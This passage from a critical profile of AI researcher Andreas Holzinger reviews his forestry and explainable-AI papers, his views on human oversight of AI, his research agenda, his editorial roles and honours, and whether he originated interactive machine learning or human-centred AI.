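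They also built a small probabilistic model in which age and season influence the length of sick leave. It gave a worker under 20 who has an accident in winter a 35.8% chance of more than three days off. Anyone can look up such figures in the model's tables. But experts had decided beforehand which factors influence which, so the figure doesn't prove that youth or winter causes worse injuries.

Ferdinand Hönigsberger, who worked on the study, took the subject further in his doctorate, *Promoting occupational safety in forest operations using artificial intelligence* (Hönigsberger, 2025). Stampfer supervised it and Holzinger was an adviser. BOKU's older profile of Holzinger lists talks with Hönigsberger on sensors that detect people in the danger zone around logging work, and with Alessa Angerschmid on a virtual-reality simulator for training cable-crane operators. Nearly all the talks with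 a practical subject concern forests, and hardly any concern farming, although the chair's title includes both.

### Counterfactuals for laser scans

Holzinger's paper from his Edmonton years proposed counterfactual explanations for pathologists. *Enhancing trust in automated 3D point cloud data interpretation through explainable counterfactuals* (2025), by Holzinger, Lukač and colleagues, applied the idea to laser scans. The co-authors included Arne Nothdurft and Christoph Gollob, BOKU colleagues who had worked on laser scanning for forest inventories before he arrived.

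Suppose a model labels a cluster of points as a vehicle. The counterfactual is then an altered cluster that the model would label as something else. If a slightly taller cluster becomes a shrub in the model's eyes, height was important to its decision. The program looks for an alteration that does well on three criteria:

- Validity: the model really does change its answer.
- Similarity: the altered cluster stays close to the original.
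- Sparsity: as little as possible changes.

In general form, the search is

$$\min_{x'} \big(L(f(x'), y'),\; d(x, x'),\; s(x, x')\big)$$

Here x is the original cluster, x′ the altered one, f the model and y′ the new label. L measures how far the model is from giving that label, d the distance between the two clusters, and s how much has changed. The three goals conflict, since a tiny change may leave the label as it was, so the program produces a range of compromises. Experts can limit the kinds of change the program tries, which should keep it from producing shapes that get the new label but mean nothing to a person.

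Holzinger and colleagues report a notable improvement in interpretability. But all three criteria describe the point clouds, and none measures whether a forester has understood the model, which causability was meant to capture. The test data weren't specific to forestry either. The code repository dzem2912 posted, *CXAI3D*, uses two public collections of aerial scans, DALES and Vaihingen, and its worked example is a vehicle. A follow-up by Rozajac, Lukač and colleagues, *Explaining 3D Semantic Segmentation Through Generative AI-Based Counterfactuals*, used generative AI to produce the altered shapes and tested the method on ShapeNet, a library of digital models of everyday objects.

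Carl Retzlaff's work has a more direct use in the forest. On steep slopes, loggers haul timber along a cable, and planners must decide where the cable corridors will run. Retzlaff, Gollob and colleagues built a tool that lets planners compare and change computer-optimised layouts (*Developing a User-Friendly Interface for Interactive Cable Corridor Planning*, 2025). Three experts tried it, and the team incorporated their suggestions. A test that small can find faults in the interface, but it can't show whether the tool leads to better corridors.

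### When the experts disagree

Putting an expert in the loop is harder when there are several experts, because they may disagree. *On the disagreement problem in Human-in-the-Loop federated machine learning* (Huelser, Mueller and colleagues, 2025), which Holzinger co-wrote, addresses this problem for federated learning, the kind of shared training planned in FeatureCloud. One hospital's pathologist may mark a doubtful cell as a tumour while a colleague elsewhere marks a similar cell as healthy, so the shared model learns from contradictory corrections. Averaging them could produce a rule that neither expert accepts, and the two can't simply look at each other's cases because the data stay at each hospital.

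In their review, Holzinger and colleagues cite research in which foresters, loggers and students agreed on about 70% of the trees to fell. In simulations, their disagreements had little effect on the size and volume of the trees after 50 years, but could affect the immediate value of the timber. Holzinger and colleagues suggest bringing the interested parties together to design a selection algorithm, then applying it in the forest without further negotiation. This is practical, but it moves human judgement from the individual tree to the design of the algorithm. A forester who notices something unusual about a tree would still need a way to overrule it.

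### Is human oversight still possible?

Holzinger took up the wider question with his Graz colleagues Kurt Zatloukal and Heimo Müller in the editorial *Is human oversight to AI systems still possible?*, published online in December 2024 and in the journal *New Biotechnology* in March 2025. Their answer is a qualified yes. Complete oversight may no longer be viable in some contexts, because large neural networks and generative AI have become too complex for people to follow. Well-chosen interventions can still preserve safety and accountability if people and AI work together and developers design the systems to be trustworthy. They suggest that explainable AI, human-in-the-loop systems and regulation can help, but acknowledge that all of these have limits.

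This position is more cautious than the one in the inaugural lecture, where explainability and robustness were supposed to ensure human control. But even qualified people often oversee machines badly. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023), Johann Laux of the Oxford Internet Institute cites a survey of oversight policies which concluded that people mostly can't perform the task. Some rely too much on the machine (*automation bias*) and some too little (*algorithm aversion*), though Laux notes that the evidence on these biases is still in dispute.

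The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, gives a medical example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Twenty-seven radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, regardless of their experience. The EDPS also rejects the assumption that a person and a machine together do better than either alone. Without clear roles and training, they may combine human slowness and bias with the machine's inflexibility.

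The editorial partly answers this objection. It gives up the idea that someone can oversee everything, and explanations may help a person who can't follow the model. They less obviously help someone who trusts it too much, since a plausible explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. The researchers in the accident study did catch a doubtful model, but they had its rules in front of them and time to think. A radiologist with a long list of patients has less time and less access to the model's rules.

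Laux would design institutions on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail, with collective decisions, limited terms and a duty to give reasons. The EDPS suggests showing how confident the system is and training people in its weaknesses. Both proposals fit the editorial's call for better oversight but are more specific. The most useful test for Holzinger's systems would be to plant errors and count how many the experts catch, with and without an explanation.

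### His position in late 2026

Holzinger still holds the chair at the Institute of Forest Engineering, according to BOKU's current research profile, whose latest entry dates from 2025. BOKU's staff directory gives a postal address at the institute in Vienna in addition to the office in Tulln. The Human-Centered AI Lab belongs to the same institute, which was part of the Department of Forest and Soil Sciences in 2022. The lab's 2025 robot paper lists the institute under the Department of Ecosystem Management, Climate and Biodiversity.

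He has also kept ties to Graz. *Medizinische Informatik, Statistik und Dokumentation* at the Medical University of Graz still lists him as principal investigator of the "Research Team Holzinger", which works with the university's institute of forensic medicine. TU Graz also keeps a profile of him. These pages don't show how he divides his time between Graz and Tulln.

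## What do his editorial roles, memberships and honours show?

Holzinger's main post outside the universities is editor-in-chief of *Machine Learning and Knowledge Extraction* (MAKE), a journal from the open-access publisher MDPI. He took the post in 2017, two years before the first issue came out, and MDPI's *Journal History* still lists him in it. The journal's original sections followed his division of the field in *Introduction to MAchine Learning & Knowledge Extraction (MAKE)* (Holzinger, 2018), with one each for data, learning, visualisation, privacy, network science, topology and entropy. The publisher's profile of the journal, *MAKE MDPI*, no longer lists sections for topology or entropy.

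That profile gives the journal an impact factor of 6.0 as of July 2025, the second highest of any MDPI journal. An impact factor is roughly the number of citations an average recent article receives in a year, so a few heavily cited papers can raise it. MAKE has one such paper, a 2023 review of the YOLO programs for recognising objects in images, which had 1,239 citations by July 2025. The impact factor is therefore weak evidence of how well Holzinger edits the journal.

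He also became an associate editor of the *IEEE Journal of Biomedical and Health Informatics*, where his subjects included explainable AI, interactive machine learning and decision support. Med Uni Graz's undated notice, *Associate Editor*, uses the word "gewählt", which can mean elected or chosen. His current profiles at BOKU and TU Graz don't mention the role, so he may have given it up.

### CD-MAKE and the computing federation IFIP

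The journal has a companion conference, the International Cross-Domain Conference for Machine Learning and Knowledge Extraction (CD-MAKE), which takes place alongside ARES, a computer security conference. SBA Research calls Holzinger a "founding member" of CD-MAKE, which suggests that he had co-founders. The fifth, sixth and seventh conferences were in 2021, 2022 and 2023, so the first was probably in 2017, the year he became editor of the journal. The journal publishes some of the conference papers. In 2023, Holzinger, Edgar Weippl and Peter Kieseberg introduced a special issue of the journal with selected papers from the 2020 meetings of CD-MAKE and ARES.

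The proceedings appear under the name of the International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP), a worldwide federation of computing societies. Their title pages list several IFIP committees, including Technical Committee 12 on artificial intelligence and Working Group 12.9 on computational intelligence. Holzinger became Austria's representative in both. TU Graz dates his role in the working group to July 2016 and in the technical committee to October 2017, while Academia Europaea dates his election to the technical committee to 2018. Neither source gives an end date.

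He has often published in the proceedings he edits. One volume he edited with Kieseberg and colleagues, *Machine Learning and Knowledge Extraction*, opens with a paper of his on Kandinsky Patterns. He also has four papers in the 2023 volume, according to dblp, a bibliography of computer science. This is common in a small field, but his journal, conference and committee roles overlap too much to count as separate endorsements. As of April 2025, the 2023 proceedings were the latest that dblp listed him as editing, so it is unclear whether he still helps to run the conference.

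### The research agenda of December 2025

Holzinger is the first author of *Research Frontiers in Machine Learning & Knowledge Extraction* (2025), an agenda he published in MAKE with Luca Longo, Angelo Cangelosi and Javier Del Ser. He wrote the first draft, and the journal accepted the paper 51 days after submission. The four authors thank an unnamed handling editor and three unnamed reviewers. They declare no conflict of interest, although Holzinger is the journal's editor-in-chief.

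The agenda replaces the seven areas of 2018 with ten "frontiers", which range from AI that is consistent with the laws of physics to energy use and AI's effects on society. It reports no new data. Two of the frontiers, on trustworthy AI and on safety, deal with human control. Under the agenda, experts should be able to approve, correct or override a system's output. The system should estimate its own uncertainty, defer to an expert when the uncertainty is high, and switch to a safe mode when it is too high to continue. For example, a forestry robot that can't tell a stump from a crouching worker would stop and ask. Developers should keep records that show who is responsible for an error.

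The plan for handing over control works only if the system detects when it can't handle an input reliably, but a model can give wrong answers with high confidence when the input is unlike its training data. The authors list several methods for detecting unfamiliar input, but acknowledge that this remains difficult when a system combines different kinds of data.

They are also more confident about oversight than Holzinger was a year earlier, when he conceded in his editorial that it can't always be complete. In the new agenda, they insist that human oversight "must remain intrinsic", but they don't discuss that concession or the evidence that overseers miss errors. They come closest in the part on explainable AI, where they call for ways to measure whether people's trust in a system matches its reliability.

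That part also sets a higher standard for explanations than his medical papers did. The authors want them to reflect $P(Y \mid do(X))$, the probability of Y if somebody *makes* X happen, instead of $P(Y \mid X)$, its probability when somebody *observes* X. For example, a storm is more likely when somebody observes a low barometer reading, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't make a storm more likely. An explanation that mixes up the two probabilities could lead a doctor to treat a symptom as the cause of a disease.

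"Causal understanding" here is something the model should have, whereas causability concerned the person's understanding. A model could therefore meet the new requirement and still leave its user confused. The agenda's discussion of explainable AI doesn't use the word "causability".

### Memberships and prizes

Academia Europaea elected Holzinger an ordinary member of its informatics section in 2019. Members nominate candidates, and the academy reviews each candidate's scholarly standing before inviting them. His election is probably his strongest general honour, because it depended on the judgement of scholars outside his own conference and journal.

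In 2020 he joined the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS), a network of machine-learning researchers. His profiles list him as a member, without details of how ELLIS selected him or for what work. ELLIS also has fellows and scholars, but he doesn't claim either title.

IFIP made him a fellow in 2021. BOKU says this was for his "pioneer work" in interactive machine learning with a human in the loop and in multimodal causability. The title recognises outstanding contributions to information processing, but it normally goes to people already active in the federation's committees or working groups, as Holzinger was.

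BOKU and SBA Research both list his most recent prize, a 2025 Most Influential Paper Award for work on the "human-in-the-loop". It is harder to assess because neither source names the body that gave it or the paper that won. The 2016 paper on interactive machine learning in health informatics is an obvious candidate because its subtitle contains "human-in-the-loop".

Two other awards from 2025 are easy to confuse with this one. The journal *Information Fusion* gave its Best Paper Award to a manifesto on explainable AI, as Fraunhofer HHI announced. Holzinger shares that prize as one of the manifesto's 19 authors. A conference on intelligent user interfaces gave its Impactful Paper Award to two other researchers for a paper on interactive machine learning.

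Academia Europaea's page also lists ten "honours and awards", but eight of them are invited talks. Another is a mention at a 2018 IFIP conference as one of Austria's top ten AI experts. The invited talks show that organisers wanted to hear him, but they are weaker evidence of his standing than a prize would be.

### Advisory work

Holzinger's seat on SBA Research's scientific board is well documented, because the centre lists him itself. His government roles are not. In the 2019 biography on Academia Europaea's website, he is described as:

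- a consultant for the Canadian, US, UK, Swiss, French, Italian and Dutch governments;
- a consultant for the German Excellence Initiative, a funding programme for universities;
- a national expert in the European Commission;
- a member of the advisory board for the German government's AI strategy, "AI made in Germany 2030";
- a member of the advisory board for Austria's "Artificial Intelligence Mission Austria 2030".

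No government source confirms any of these roles. The consultancies are also listed, in the same words, in the author's note to Holzinger's 2021 paper on multi-modal causability and in his Austria-Forum entry, so the three texts count as one piece of evidence. "Consultant" may mean that he assessed research proposals for public funding bodies, which is ordinary work for a professor and much less than advising a government on policy. His current profiles at BOKU, TU Graz and SBA Research do not include the list.

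### Publications and citations

By April 2025, dblp listed 129 journal items and 208 conference papers by Holzinger. Some of the journal items are short introductions to special issues rather than research articles. TU Graz lists five more papers from January to March 2026, on subjects including the carbon footprint of language models and tissue maps for digital pathology.

Citation totals are less certain. According to his biography, in June 2019 he had more than 11,000 citations and an h-index of 48, meaning that 48 of his papers had at least 48 citations each. Exaly's automated list showed 15,308 citations, 425 papers and an h-index of 56 in February 2024, but it includes work by a plant biologist with the same name. Four of its 20 most-cited papers are by the plant biologist, including one on how green algae survive drying out. Without the plant papers, the list's h-index is 49. That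 isn't directly comparable with the 2019 figure because databases differ in which citations they count.

The papers near the top of the list are more informative than the totals because they show that other researchers have used work from both halves of his career. His 2005 usability guide had 664 citations, his 2019 causability paper had 647 and his 2016 paper on interactive machine learning had 563.

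### Was he first?

His profiles credit him with having "pioneered" interactive machine learning with a human in the loop. Jerry Alan Fails and Dan Olsen published the paper "Interactive Machine Learning" in 2003, about nine years before Holzinger's lecture at Carnegie Mellon and 11 years before his paper with Igor Jurisica.

Boise State University's *Jerry Alan Fails Receives IUI 2025 Impactful Paper Award* describes their method, in which the user trains a program to classify parts of an image, looks at the result and corrects it. Their tool, Crayons, let people do this by painting. Someone who wanted a camera to recognise hands could paint over a hand in a picture, see which other areas the program had mistaken for hands, and paint again. The method meets Holzinger's 2016 definition because the person intervenes during the learning. Their paper won an award in 2003 and has had more than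 780 citations.

Holzinger therefore didn't originate the idea, but he can fairly claim to have promoted it early in medical informatics. He also extended it beyond classification, as in the ant-colony experiment. "Pioneered" is defensible if it refers to that work, but the profiles don't limit the word to that.

The claim that he coined "Human-Centred AI" is weaker. It comes from scilog's interview, where the journalist makes it without quoting Holzinger. His group was using the name Human-Centered AI Lab by July 2019, but Stanford University had opened its Institute for Human-Centered AI that March. The American computer scientist Ben Shneiderman was also publishing on human-centered AI, under that name, by 2020. Holzinger may have arrived at the phrase independently, but nothing in his record shows that he used it first.

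No single definition dominates the field either. Schmager, Pappas and Vassilakopoulou, in *Defining Human-Centered AI*, review the many definitions in the literature and propose another. Guest (2025), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, cites Holzinger once, in a list of examples that also includes Stanford's institute. She quotes definitions from IBM and others but not his, and doesn't treat him as the founder of the field.

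Olivia Guest, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, makes a criticism that applies to Holzinger's approach. She argues that all AI is already human-centred, because it takes over some human mental work and depends on people to function. Many of those people are unseen, such as the low-paid workers who refine a chatbot's output. They are also "in the loop", but without the authority that Holzinger wants to give a pathologist or a forester. Guest thinks researchers should ask whether a system enhances, replaces or displaces human skill. Explainability doesn't answer that question, and in her view no technical feature can guarantee human values unless people keep defending them.

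Guest's definition of AI is so broad that it covers an abacus and an alarm clock, which makes it easy to conclude that all AI is human-centred. Holzinger's distinction still holds, since a pathologist who can correct a model is better placed than one who can't. But her question about skill is a good one for his lab, because the System Causability Scale has no item on whether doctors could still make the diagnosis without the software.
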